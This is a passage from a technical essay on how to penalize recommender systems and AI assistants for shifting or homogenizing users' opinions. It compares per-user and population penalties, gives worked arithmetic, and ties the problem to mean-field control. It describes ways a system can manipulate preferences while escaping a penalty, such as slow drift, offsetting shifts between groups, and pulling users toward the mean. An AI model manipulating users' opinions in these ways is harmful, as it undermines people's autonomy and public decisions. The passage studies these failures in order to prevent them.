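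An example from the paper shows how this differs from a penalty. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The path-specific agent scores every route as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person has fallen in for some other reason, it takes the short path. A penalty for pushing people into rivers would also work, but the designer would have to think of it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues want a method for cases such as political views, where nobody can write down which changes deserve a penalty.

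Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. Over 100 runs, it slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. It didn't stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. The objective doesn't penalize this remaining change, so it keeps people safe only if they are what the paper calls stable, meaning unlikely to be harmed by unintended influence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people meet influences from many directions. The default history summaries in Shu and colleagues' experiment are some evidence against this, because they shifted readers' opinions although nobody had asked for a slant.

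The two methods are mathematically closer than they look, because both score items by preferences that the system can't influence. They differ in which preferences determine the user's choices. In Carroll and colleagues' objective, the user picks items with their real, shifted preferences, so drift from any source tends to lower the items' value by the safe standard. In the path-specific calculation, the substituted preferences also determine the clicks, so the drift doesn't affect the score.

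### Later criticism and the lack of tests on real users

Two years later, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) classed both methods as objectives that judge a system by the preferences people would have had without it, and showed that such objectives can still reward unwanted influence. In one example, Derek dreams of being a poet but would be miserable as one. A system that follows his present wishes encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it, however unhappy he is. Judging by initial preferences can also reward a system for undoing changes in what people want. If a user starts out as a conspiracy theorist and later loses interest, the best policy by that standard is to draw them back in.

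A stricter version forbids the system from altering the course of a person's preferences at all. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing. The examples are deliberately tiny, so they prove that these failures can happen but don't show how common they are. The paper leaves work with real human data to the future.

Nobody appears to have trained a recommender for real users with either objective, though the closest work uses real data for part of the problem. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), by Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, including researchers at Meta, balances clicks against harmful content in a model where recommendations change users' interests. It starts from real film data but simulates what happens next, and it penalizes harm rather than change. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm,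 2023) analysed Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 and found that it had become harder over time for users to change their preferences. That result covers only users whose preferences had changed by the paper's measure, and ratings alone can't show that Amazon's recommendations were responsible.

Other researchers are working on the prediction step, using language models in place of a network trained on clicks. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users saw only action and horror films and began to rate those genres higher, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations. This matches a known effect of repeated exposure in people, but the researchers call for more validation on other datasets. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) compares models' predictions with real people's ratings of a belief from 0 to 100. Four leading models were given a participant's earlier rating and the transcript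 of the participant's conversation with an AI, and they predicted the rating after the conversation. They did this with and without the participant's demographic details and personality scores. A developer of a chat assistant would need to make harder predictions, because a penalty applied in training has to cover conversations that no real user has had yet.

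## Why a per-user penalty can pass a system that homogenizes a population

A per-user penalty does limit how far a system can change the distribution of opinion. If every user stays close to where they started, the population as a whole can't have moved far. Lanzetti and colleagues use the exact version of this in their proofs. For squared distances, it is:

W₂² ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ′ − xᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is user i's opinion at baseline, xᵢ′ is the same user's opinion later, n is the number of users, and W₂ is the type 2 Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. The right-hand side is a summed penalty on squared movement, divided by n. As with the five people on the scale, the inequality holds because the users' actual moves are one of the available transport plans.

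Neither the mean nor the SD can change by more than the root-mean-square (RMS) movement of users, which is the square root of their average squared movement. For example, halving an SD of 1 requires an RMS movement of at least 0.5. A developer can therefore prevent homogenization by measuring everyone's movement from a fixed starting point and enforcing a strict enough limit on this movement.

Such a limit would also rule out most of what a useful assistant does. In Hewitt and colleagues' chatbot experiment, ratings on US politics moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while their SD rose by 0.11. To guarantee in advance that the SD would change by no more than 0.11, a developer would have to hold the RMS movement to 0.11, less than an eighth of the average movement after ten minutes of ordinary conversation, though part of that movement was inconsistency in people's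 answers. Developers would probably set a looser limit, which would allow large changes in the population.

### The same penalty for different outcomes

In the earlier example, a million users have opinions that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. If a system moves them by an RMS distance of 0.05, the penalty on squared movement is an average of 0.05² = 0.0025 per user, or 2,500 in total, whichever way they move. The table compares three possible patterns of movement, using illustrative arithmetic rather than results from a published study.

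| Pattern | Penalty per user | Mean | Variance | Users more than 2 units from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | – | 0 | 1 | 45,500 |
| Each user moves 0.05 up or down at random | 0.0025 | about 0 | 1.0025 (+0.25%) | 45,800 |
| Every user moves up by 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 1 | 45,800 |
| Every user moves 5% of the way to the mean | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.9025 (−9.75%) | 35,300 |

Under the pull towards the mean, someone at 2 moves to 1.9 and someone at 0.2 moves to 0.19. Hardly anyone would notice such a change in themselves, but the population's variance falls by nearly a tenth, and the number of people with unusual views falls by more than a fifth.

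The penalty is the same because it leaves out the term that matters most for spread. If d is the distance each user moves, with a sign for direction, then:

new variance = old variance + 2 Cov(x, d) + Var(d)

Cov(x, d) is the covariance between where people start and how they move. It is negative when people with high positions tend to move down and those with low positions tend to move up. For the pull, the covariance is −0.05, so the middle term is −0.1, forty times the size of the last term, 0.0025. The squared per-user penalty equals Var(d) plus the square of the average move. It doesn't include the covariance, because a covariance can't be computed from a single user's movement.

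Replacing the square with another function of distance doesn't help. Suppose each user again moves by 5% of their distance from the mean, but a coin toss decides whether they move towards it or away. Each user moves exactly as far as under the pull, so a penalty on the sum of the distances moved, the sum of their squares, the largest move or the moves beyond a tolerance is the same in both cases. But the variance rises by 0.25% with the coin toss, instead of falling by 9.75% as it does with the pull.

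Giving everyone the same answer, as in the earlier calculation, also produces the pull when that answer matches the average opinion. Opinions would move randomly only if the influences on them were unrelated to what each person already thinks.

A penalty on the Wasserstein distance would be smaller for the random pattern, where the distance is about 0.001, than for the shared move or the pull, where it is 0.05. Because it would penalize the shared move and the pull equally, a developer who objects specifically to homogenization also has to measure the spread.

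Carroll and colleagues' proposed penalty has a further gap, because their D is zero whenever a user picks an item midway between their old and new preferences. If a recommender moved every simulated user halfway to the group's centre at 130° and got each of them to choose such an item, D from the initial preferences would be zero for everyone, although the SD of their preferences would fall from 20° to 10°. For example, a user who started at 150° would end at 140° and pick an item at 145°. Carroll and colleagues' simulation didn't produce this outcome, but their objective permits it.

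### Many small steps

A penalty on squared weekly changes largely missed slow drift for one person, and slow drift can also homogenize a population. Suppose a developer releases a new version of an assistant each month and compares users' opinions after each release with their opinions just before it. Each version moves every user's opinion 5% of the remaining way to the mean. After fourteen versions, the SD is 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49, times its original value. The table shows how three penalties would treat this gradual change and a single version that made the same change at once. These figures are also illustrative arithmetic.

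| Penalty, average per user | Fourteen small pulls | One large pull |
|---|---|---|
| Squared movement, added up over releases | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Absolute movement, added up over releases | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Squared distance from the original opinion, at the end | 0.26 | 0.26 |

When the squared changes are added up, the gradual route's penalty is thirteen times smaller. With smaller pulls of 0.5%, the same change takes about 143 releases and the total is below 0.002. In general, dividing a move into n equal steps divides the sum of squares by n, so a system that moved slowly enough could bring about almost any change with almost no penalty. This wouldn't require planning by the system, because a developer who approved every version that passed its own monthly test would get the same result.

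Penalizing absolute movement closes the gap because each user keeps moving in one direction, so the steps add up to the full distance however many there are. It also deters small moves better. Halving a move quarters its squared penalty, so if engagement rises in proportion to movement, a small enough move is always worth making. An absolute penalty shrinks only in proportion to the move, so with a high enough weight, no move is worthwhile.

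But adding up absolute movement also penalizes people for changing their minds and changing back. Someone who moves up by 0.05 and back down seven times ends where they began with a penalty of 0.7, more than the 0.41 for the average user in the population whose SD halved. Random variation in survey answers would also add to the total. Measuring from a fixed baseline avoids this because only the final distance counts. But a penalty of 0.26 from a fixed baseline could mean that the SD has halved, that everyone has moved up by half a unit, or that people have moved in unrelated directions and become more varied.

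The calculation assumes that every pull lasts, which may be too pessimistic. In Lanzetti and colleagues' model, people give some weight, α, to their initial opinion and some, β, to their current one, and the recommendation gets the rest. If everyone always receives a recommendation at the population's mean, the model implies that after k rounds the SD is its original value multiplied by:

η + βᵏ(1 − η), where η = α / (1 − β)

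If the recommendation has a weight of 0.05 and the initial opinion has none, the SD falls to 0.49 after fourteen rounds, as before. If the initial opinion also has a weight of 0.05, the SD is 0.61 after fourteen rounds and eventually settles at 0.5. If its weight is 0.2, the SD never falls below 0.8. So the small steps shrink the SD toward zero only when the initial opinion has no weight.

The evidence is mixed on which of these cases is realistic. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, most of the effect of one persuasive conversation disappeared within months, which suggests that people drift back toward their earlier views. But the participants had stopped talking to the persuader, while users of an assistant generally keep talking to it.

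### Tolerances and close votes

A tolerance is useful for individual users because it excludes the ordinary inconsistency in their answers. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues describe their safe shifts as defining a "trust region" within which they treat a system's behaviour as safe.

Moves small enough for a tolerance to ignore can add up to a large change across a population. Suppose the developer ignores any move of up to 0.1 SD. A system could then move everyone up by 0.1 SD without penalty. In the earlier example, a shift of that size took 40,000 of the million users across the midpoint. The system could also move everyone 0.1 SD towards the mean, stopping anyone who reached it. This would reduce the variance by 15%, also without penalty.

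Averaging over many users cancels most of the noise that justifies the tolerance, but it doesn't cancel a shift in a common direction. A change too small to detect in one person can therefore be obvious in a large enough sample, so a developer could reasonably set a much smaller tolerance for the population than for any individual.

Small shifts matter most when a decision depends on a majority. Suppose opinions follow a normal distribution and 49% of voters support a proposal, which puts the cutoff for support 0.025 SDs above the mean. If every voter moves 0.05 SDs toward support, the cutoff is 0.025 SDs below the new mean, and support rises to 51%. About 20,000 in every million voters have changed sides, but the squared penalty is still 0.0025 per user. If support had started at 40%, the same shift would have raised it to about 42%, and the proposal would still have failed. The effect of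 a shift depends on where the population started, which a sum of individual distances does not measure.

Homogenization can also change election results, usually those that depend on voters away from the middle. In a country where parties need 5% of the vote to enter parliament, a party might be supported by the 5.2% of the population furthest to one side. A 5% pull towards the mean would reduce its support to about 4.3%, and it would lose all its seats. Real elections also depend on turnout, strength of feeling and other events during the campaign, so these figures are only a rough guide to scale. For comparison, Shu and colleagues' default history summaries shifted readers by about 0.14 SDs, nearly three times the shift in these examples, though the researchers measured it immediately after the reading.

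### An experiment with groups of three

There is limited evidence from real people on whether individual opinion change and convergence always occur together, but *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* measured both. The researchers recruited 1,465 people through the survey platform Prolific. The final sample was 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three whose members all completed the study. Each group discussed one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. The researchers included at least one supporter and one opponent in each group where they could.

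Before the discussion, members of 128 groups spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them about their reasoning. It had instructions to stay neutral and not to try to make anyone less extreme. Members of 132 groups answered similar questions in writing by themselves, and members of the other 131 watched an unrelated video. Each group then talked by text for ten minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7 at the start, after the preparation and after the discussion.

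Individual movement over the whole session was nearly equal across the three arms, at 0.73 points in the AI arm, 0.76 in the writing arm and 0.79 in the video arm, and no difference was close to significant (p ≥ 0.43). During the discussion, the distance between a group's most extreme opinions shrank by 0.56 points in the AI arm, 0.45 in the writing arm and 0.37 in the video arm, and the paper describes convergence as strongest after AI reflection. A per-user penalty over the whole session would be about the same for all three arms. Over the discussion alone, it would favour AI reflection, because participants in that arm moved less than those in the video arm (0.55 points against 0.70, p = 0.044).

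The pattern fits the arithmetic above, but the difference in convergence may be due to chance. The published p-values (below 0.001 for the AI and writing arms, 0.008 for the video arm) are for tests of whether each arm converged at all, not whether one converged more than another. The video arm's p-value implies a standard error of about 0.14 points. If the AI arm's was similar, the 0.19-point gap between the two arms is about one standard error of the difference, and chance alone would often produce a gap that large.

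The convergence figures also leave out the preparation stage, when participants in the AI arm moved more than the others (0.42 points, against 0.24 in the video arm). If reflection widened some disagreements and discussion then narrowed them again, the narrowing would count as convergence.

Convergence within small groups also does not necessarily homogenize a population. In the 88 groups that had no opposing views, discussion raised people's average distance from the neutral point from 2.08 to 2.39, on a scale where 3 is the maximum. In the 303 mixed groups, that distance barely changed. If like-minded groups at both ends of the scale move away from neutral in this way, the members of each group can become more alike while the population spreads apart.

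The paper takes the equal amounts of overall movement as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer or over-influence participants. Equal amounts can't establish that, because very different patterns of opinion change can produce the same amount of movement, just as three very different patterns all had a penalty of 0.0025. Better evidence is that average opinion moved in the same direction in every arm, with participants turning slightly against facial recognition and work requirements whether or not they had talked to the chatbot.

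### The dispute over imperceptible effects

A developer could still ask why a system should be penalized for a change that no user would notice. Moral philosophers have argued over a similar question since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan, 2021) restates Parfit's best-known case, in which each of a thousand torturers presses a button that gives the same thousand victims a shock too weak to feel. Together, the shocks leave every victim in agony. Parfit offered two explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. Either each one adds imperceptibly to the pain of a thousand people, which makes a large total, or each belongs to a group that together causes great suffering.

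Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, considers factories that scatter a toxin so widely that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one factory. Each owner seems entitled to say that their pollution makes no difference. Kagan argues that this is a mistake and that the consequences of the individual act are enough to condemn it. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) explains the reasoning for cases with a threshold. Buying one chicken usually changes nothing, but if one purchase in N leads to N more chicken deaths, the expected effect of each purchase is one death. A close vote has the same structure, because a slight shift has a small chance of changing the result for everyone.

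Critics object that some harms have no sharp threshold for a single contribution to cross. Shrader-Frechette (1987) had already argued that Parfit's account of imperceptible harms was less simple than he claimed, and she preferred probabilistic risk assessment. A developer could apply the same approach to opinion shifts by estimating how likely a shift is to change a decision and how much harm would follow.

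The puzzle is easier when one company's system causes all the shifts, because the company can't call its contribution negligible when the total effect is large. It is harder when several companies' models each move people slightly in the same direction, as the six models in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment did, because each company could say its own effect was too small to matter.

One of McMahan's variations is closer to the position of a single company. Each of a thousand people gives one barely perceptible shock to each of a thousand victims, and no two people share a victim, so nobody receives more than one shock. Each person causes as much total pain as a torturer does in McMahan's version of Parfit's case, where the shocks are also barely perceptible. McMahan still judges these acts less seriously wrong than the torturers' acts, because they don't contribute to great suffering in any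 individual.

By that reasoning, if an opinion shift harms only the person whose opinion shifts, a million tiny shifts are a fairly small matter, and a per-user penalty with a tolerance is about right. But the result of a referendum affects everyone, including people who never used the system. Each small shift then contributes to one large effect on the same people, as each torturer's shock does.

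## How to penalize a change in the population's opinion distribution

A per-user penalty ignores whether people's movements add up, and a penalty on the distribution ignores who moved. A developer who cares about both can put both into one objective:

J = (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ − β₁ · (1/N) Σᵢ c(xᵢ′ − xᵢ) − β₂ · D(μ′, μ)

N is the number of users, and rᵢ is the task reward from user i, such as a score for helpful answers. xᵢ is that user's baseline opinion, and xᵢ′ is their opinion with the system. The function c turns the change in opinion into a penalty, for example by squaring it. μ and μ′ are the distributions of all users' baseline and later opinions, and D measures how far apart the two distributions are. The weights β₁ and β₂ set the strength of the penalties. Researchers have published work on each part of this design sketch, but nobody is known to have trained a system on all three terms together.

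The third term is the difficult one because it depends on everybody at once, while a system learns from one conversation at a time.

### Choosing a distance

Some distances compare only the share of people at each position. Total variation is the share of the population that would have to change position to turn one distribution into the other. If C moves from 5 to 5.5 on the 0-to-10 scale, the total variation is one fifth, the same as if C had moved to 9.5. The Kullback–Leibler divergence also ignores how far people move, and it becomes infinite when someone reaches a position that nobody held at baseline. Both measures suit unordered categories, such as the party people would vote for. On an ordered scale, the Wasserstein distance is better because it grows with the length of the move, from 0.1 if C moves to 5.5 to 0.9 if C moves to 9.5.

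For two normal distributions, the squared type 2 version is also the sum of the squared change in the mean and the squared change in the SD. In the earlier example, a shared move of 0.05 changes only the mean and a 5% pull towards the mean changes only the SD, but both give 0.0025. A developer who objects mainly to homogenization can give the SD term more weight, or replace D with an index of spread.

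### A weighted cost or a hard limit

A weighted penalty permits any shift whose value to the operator exceeds the penalty. Suppose that shifting average opinion by m earns the operator a·m per user in engagement and that the penalty is βm². The most profitable shift is then a/(2β), which is never zero and doubles if engagement becomes twice as valuable. A hard limit does not change with the value of engagement. It makes most sense when serious harm begins at a known point. In the example of a proposal with 49% support, any shift above 0.025 SDs produced a majority, so a limit of 0.01 SDs would prevent that outcome.

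But a hard limit can also leave the system with no good options, because if outside events carry opinion past the limit, the only way to comply may be to push people back. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) prefer to put fairness, which they take to include avoiding polarization, into the objective as a soft constraint. They argue that this lets a recommender balance its goals over a longer period, while a rule applied at every step may reduce engagement a lot in the short term.

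Hard limits work best on things the system controls directly. A recommender can guarantee that a tenth of every list comes from each viewpoint, but it has no such control over the SD of its users' opinions next month. As a compromise, the developer can set a limit on the average opinion shift over a quarter and enforce it by adjusting the weight β₂, raising it while the measured shift is above the limit and lowering it while the shift is below.

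### Why one conversation earns almost no signal

Variance gives the simplest example of the training problem. If one user at position x moves by a small distance d, the variance changes by about 2d(x − m)/N, where m is the population's mean and N is the number of users. Among a million users with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, someone who moves from 2 to 1.9 lowers the variance by 0.0000004. That change is negligible next to the task reward from the same conversation, so it will have almost no effect on training.

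The developer could instead give every conversation in a week the same penalty, based on how much the variance changed that week. This penalty would be large enough to matter, but it would not distinguish the conversations that caused the change from the others. If the other users each move by about 0.05 in random directions, they raise the variance by about 0.0025. By chance, that rise varies by about 0.0001 from week to week, which is 250 times the contribution of the person who moved from 2 to 1.9.

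### A price for movement at each position

A better method is to calculate what a small movement at each position does to the population penalty, and to charge for it immediately. If P is the penalty, the price of movement at position x is:

p(x) = N · ∂P/∂xᵢ, for a user i at position x

Multiplying by N follows from the objective, because the task reward from one conversation also has a weight of only 1/N in J's average reward. Multiplying all of J by N puts every term on the scale of a single conversation, which then contributes its task reward, minus β₁ times the per-user penalty, minus β₂ · p(x) · d. The factor p(x) also stays finite as the population grows, because of a rule restated in *Ito-Wentzell-Lions formula for measure dependent random fields* (2019): for a smooth function of the distribution of N points, the derivative with respect to one point is 1/N times a quantity that depends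 only on the distribution and that point's position.

Suppose the penalty is the amount by which the variance has fallen below its baseline, and the population starts with mean 0 and variance 1. The marginal penalty for a user at opinion x is then −2(x − m), where m is the mean, so the move from 2 to 1.9 contributes −4 × −0.1 = 0.4 before weighting. If every user moves 5% of the way to the mean, the average contribution is 0.1, close to the true fall in variance of 0.0975. If a coin toss decides whether each user moves 5% inward or outward, the positive and negative contributions cancel on average. The marginal penalty therefore distinguishes these two patterns, which every per-user penalty treated alike.

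For the squared type 2 Wasserstein distance on a single scale, the marginal penalty is 2(x − b), where b is the baseline position of the person with the same rank. The table shows both marginal penalties for the five people after A and E each move one point inward.

| | Baseline | Now | Price, fall in variance | Price, squared Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
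| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| E | 8 | 7 | −4 | −2 |

If the marginal penalty for a person is positive, moving them up the scale increases the total penalty and moving them down reduces it. If it is negative, the reverse is true. Both penalties reward the system for moving A and E back outward. The variance penalty also rewards it for moving B and D outward, although neither had moved before.

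In practice, the developer would repeat a cycle:

1. Survey a sample of users and estimate the current distribution.
2. Compare it with the baseline and calculate the price at each position.
3. In each conversation, estimate the user's position and how far the conversation moved them, and subtract the weighted charge from the reward.
4. Survey again before the prices are out of date.

The last step matters because the same rewards and penalties apply to every conversation. If they favor outward movement for too long, the system can overshoot the baseline, and the next set will push everyone back.

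Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, simulated a recommender with a similar cycle. It holds each user's recommendation fixed for 60 steps while opinions settle, estimates the opinions from clicks and then adjusts the recommendations. Opinions lie on a scale from −1 to 1, and the penalty for each is its squared distance outside the range from −0.5 to 0.5. The recommender also learns how a recommendation to one user affects the others, so its adjustments account for both direct and indirect influence. With 15 simulated users, the final polarization penalty was about 9.3% lower, and engagement about 1.3% higher, than with a version that treated users as unconnected. This is evidence that the cycle can work on a very small scale. But the penalty is a sum over users, and opinions inside the range add nothing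 to it, so it would be zero if all 15 users converged on 0.3.

### The same correction in mean-field control

Mathematicians who study very large populations of decision-makers use the same correction. *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa* (Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues, 2023) compares two problems in which each person's costs depend on the distribution of the whole population. In a mean-field game, each player minimizes their own cost and takes the distribution as given, because one player is too small to change it. In mean-field control, a planner chooses one rule for everybody, so changing the rule also changes the distribution. The equations for the best choice differ by one kind of term, which measures how movement at a given position affects everyone else's costs and is the correction needed for a population penalty.

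If each conversation in training takes the distribution as given, the system learns to act like the players in a mean-field game. But the operator is in the planner's position because it runs one model in all the conversations. Carmona and colleagues show that changing self-interested players' objectives in the right way can lead them to behave exactly as a planner would want. Adding the penalty to each conversation's reward has the same purpose.

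*Mean Field Production Output Control with Sticky Prices* (2018) applies the idea to producers who sell at a common price. One producer's extra output lowers that price by an amount proportional to 1/N, but this reduces the income of all N producers, so the total loss is substantial even when N is large. The paper therefore gives each producer an adjusted cost that includes the effect of its output on the other producers.

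However, the planner's solution is unstable. Carmona and colleagues show that any single player can do better by abandoning it while the others comply. Competing AI companies would face the same incentive. A company that dropped its population penalty would keep all the extra engagement, while the resulting change in public opinion would affect everyone.

### Objectives that depend on a whole distribution

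Reinforcement learning researchers have developed a similar method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each combination of situation and action has a fixed reward, and the objective is the sum of these rewards, weighted by how often each combination occurs. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) allows the objective to be any differentiable function of those frequencies. One of its examples is the squared distance from a target distribution, which describes the behaviour of an expert the agent should imitate.

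The usual algorithms don't work for such objectives because they assign each situation a value, meaning the total reward to expect from there on. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2020) explains that this value isn't well defined when the objective is not a simple sum. With opinions, the problem is that whether the system should move someone from 2 to 1.9 depends on where the other 999,999 people are.

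*On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) replaces the missing reward with a pseudo-reward, the gradient of the objective at the current frequencies. For variance, the pseudo-reward for a person at x is (x − m)², and the penalty comes from its slope, 2(x − m). The slope is accurate only for small moves, so a developer who expects large ones should base the penalty on the difference in pseudo-reward before and after the conversation. For the 5% pull, this difference gives an average penalty of exactly 0.0975.

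Estimating the frequencies is one of the main difficulties the paper identifies, because a large problem has too many situations to count. A population penalty is less demanding, since it requires only the distribution of answers to each monitored question, which the developer can estimate from a survey. The two fields also overlap mathematically. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) relies on a proof that every problem of this type with a concave objective is equivalent to a mean-field game.

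### Large individual changes behind a stable distribution

A developer with a good estimate of the price might be tempted to drop the per-user term. The best argument for keeping it is the 2023 result of Lanzetti and colleagues, in which each user keeps receiving one recommendation drawn from the same distribution as the initial opinions. If that distribution is normal with an SD of σ, and initial opinions retain a weight of η in the long run, then:

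expected squared individual change = 2(1 − η)² σ²

squared Wasserstein distance = σ² (1 − √(η² + (1 − η)²))²

As η approaches 0, the first quantity approaches twice the variance and the second approaches zero. Setting σ = 1 in the formulas shows how both quantities behave at intermediate values of η.

| Weight of initial opinion (η) | Squared individual change | Squared Wasserstein distance | Final SD |
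|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.62 | 0.009 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.086 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The population distance is the same at 0.1 and 0.9, although the squared individual change is 81 times as large at 0.1. A developer who looked only at the distribution couldn't tell a system with hardly any influence from one that had replaced most of what its users thought.

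The result depends on users keeping the same recommendation. If the system draws a new one in every round, the random influences on each person average out over time. Suppose initial opinions have no weight and people's current opinions have a weight of 0.8. Lanzetti and colleagues' formula for this case implies that the standard deviation of opinions settles at a third of its original value, even though the recommendations are as varied as the population's opinions were initially. A population penalty would clearly detect this change.

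### Offsetting between groups

One group's opinions can also become more uniform without changing the overall distribution, if another group's opinions spread out. Suppose three speakers of one language hold opinions of 2, 5 and 8, and three speakers of another hold 4, 5 and 6. A system moves the first group to 4, 5 and 6, and the second to 2, 5 and 8. The six opinions are 2, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8 both before and after, so a population penalty is zero whichever distance the developer chose, even though the first group has lost two thirds of its spread. The per-user term is above zero, since four people have moved two points each, but it would be just as large if the same amount of movement had made both groups converge.

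The penalty can encourage this kind of offsetting. Once one group's opinions have converged, the system is rewarded for moving anyone's opinions outward, and training will favour shifting the users who are easiest to influence. Those users may belong to a group that was not involved in the original change.

### Pushing people apart to restore a target

Opinions can also converge for reasons unrelated to the system. Suppose an earthquake resolves much of a city's disagreement about building codes, and the SD of opinion falls from 1 to 0.8. If the baseline is the old distribution, the penalty for the fall in variance is 0.36. The system can remove this penalty by moving everyone 25% further from the mean, so that someone 1.6 units away ends up 2 units away.

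The average squared movement is only 0.04, so full restoration improves the system's objective unless β₁ is at least nine times β₂. Because the per-user penalty is squared, a small enough push improves the objective whatever the weights. A per-user penalty on absolute movement would protect people near the middle, but the system would still restore variety by making the most extreme people more extreme, since it gains by pushing outward anyone further than β₁/(2β₂) from the mean.

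### Managing opinion and punishing agreement

An operator that uses such a penalty could fairly be called a manager of public opinion, because it has to estimate what people think, choose a reference distribution and train its product to keep them near it. Control researchers already describe the work in similar language. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (2024) treats the recommender as the control input in a Friedkin–Johnsen model, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues list "opinion control" among the usual goals in the field. *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (2024) has "Reinforcement Learning Based Manipulation" in its subtitle. If a government or a new owner changed the reference, the same software could move people's opinions toward it, and users would have difficulty noticing.

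An operator that applies no penalty isn't neutral either, since its system may still shift opinion. But unintended influence at least has no target that someone else could take over.

The penalty can also apply when people agree for good reasons. In Hewitt and colleagues' research, the deliberative polls that served as the standard of legitimate influence reduced the SD by 0.13 points. A penalty on falls in the SD would therefore penalize a chatbot for matching that standard. It would not have penalized the chatbots in the experiment, because their users' ratings became slightly more spread out.

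A partial remedy is to penalize the system for moving people together without rewarding it for moving them apart. This removes the incentive to revive the argument about building codes, but random movements no longer cancel out. In the coin-toss example, users who move inward incur an average penalty of 0.1 and the others earn no credit, so the average over everyone is 0.05. That is half the penalty for a real pull towards the mean, even though the spread of opinions in the coin-toss example has barely changed. Errors in estimating people's opinions would produce false penalties in the same way.

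Penalizing changes in each subgroup's opinion distribution separately would expose the offsetting shifts in the two language groups. The developer then has to decide which groups count, and may need to record users' religion or politics to sort them into groups. Shifts can still offset each other within a broad group, and estimates for small groups are noisy. If each group contains only one person, the squared Wasserstein penalty becomes a per-user penalty on squared movement.

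The developer can also penalize only the system's contribution to the shift, by comparing the current distribution with the one that would exist without the system. After the earthquake, both would have an SD of 0.8, so the penalty would give the system no reason to reverse the earthquake's effect. Leaving opinion where it would otherwise have been is also a more defensible aim for the operator. This comparison requires a credible estimate of what people would have thought without the system, which is hard to obtain when almost everyone uses AI.

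Even a perfect estimate of the assistant's contribution would not protect justified agreement. If an assistant explains the engineering evidence so well that a million people come to agree about building codes, the assistant caused that agreement, and the penalty applies in full. The developer could exempt factual questions, but policy disputes usually mix facts with preferences. Hackenburg and colleagues found accurate and inaccurate claims about equally persuasive, so the size of a shift doesn't help identify whether it was justified. Someone still has to judge whether what the assistant told people was true and gave them good reason to agree.

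## Choosing an index of dispersion, polarization or diversity

A developer can summarize each distribution with an index and penalize the change in that index, instead of measuring the distance between the two distributions. Many indices exist, and the same change can count as good under one and bad under another.

Suppose a survey uses a five-point scale, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In population A, 20% of people are at each point. In population B, half are at 2 and half are at 4. If a system turns A into B, the variance falls from 2 to 1 and the effective number of positions falls from 5 to 2, but the Esteban–Ray index of polarization rises from 0.32 to 0.50. A developer who fears division would reward the system for this change if they measured division by variance, but penalize it if they used the Esteban–Ray index.

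The word "polarization" is also ambiguous. *SimPol* (2026) draws on a review by Bramson and colleagues that distinguishes nine ways of measuring it on a single scale. These include the distance between the two most extreme opinions, which falls from 4 to 2 here, and the number of empty gaps along the scale, which rises from zero to one.

### Variance

variance = Σᵢ pᵢ (yᵢ − m)²

Here pᵢ is the share of people at position yᵢ, and m is the mean. The variance is easy to estimate and to turn into a penalty for each movement, but distributions with very different shapes can have the same variance.

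Lee and Sobel (2024), in *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index*, object that the variance falls when people on the same side move closer to each other. If a quarter of the population is at each of 1, 2, 4 and 5, the variance is 2.5. If everyone then moves to their own side's average, 1.5 or 4.5, the sides are as far apart as before and more united, yet the variance drops to 2.25.

Lee and Sobel propose measuring the Wasserstein distance from the actual distribution to one with everyone at the two ends of the scale. A shorter distance means more polarization. Even with this index, the ranking of A and B can depend on the type of distance used. With half the people sent to each end, the type 1 distance is 0.8 for A and 1.0 for B, so B is less polarized. The type 2 distance, which squares each movement, is 1.10 for A and 1.00 for B, so B is more polarized.

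### Bimodality

A bimodal distribution has two peaks. The most common test is the bimodality coefficient:

BC = (γ² + 1) / κ

γ is the skewness, a measure of asymmetry, and κ is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Polarization*, give a benchmark of about 0.55, the value for an even spread along a continuous scale, with higher values suggesting two or more peaks. B scores 1, the maximum. A scores 0.59, so it already counts as bimodal although it has no peaks at all.

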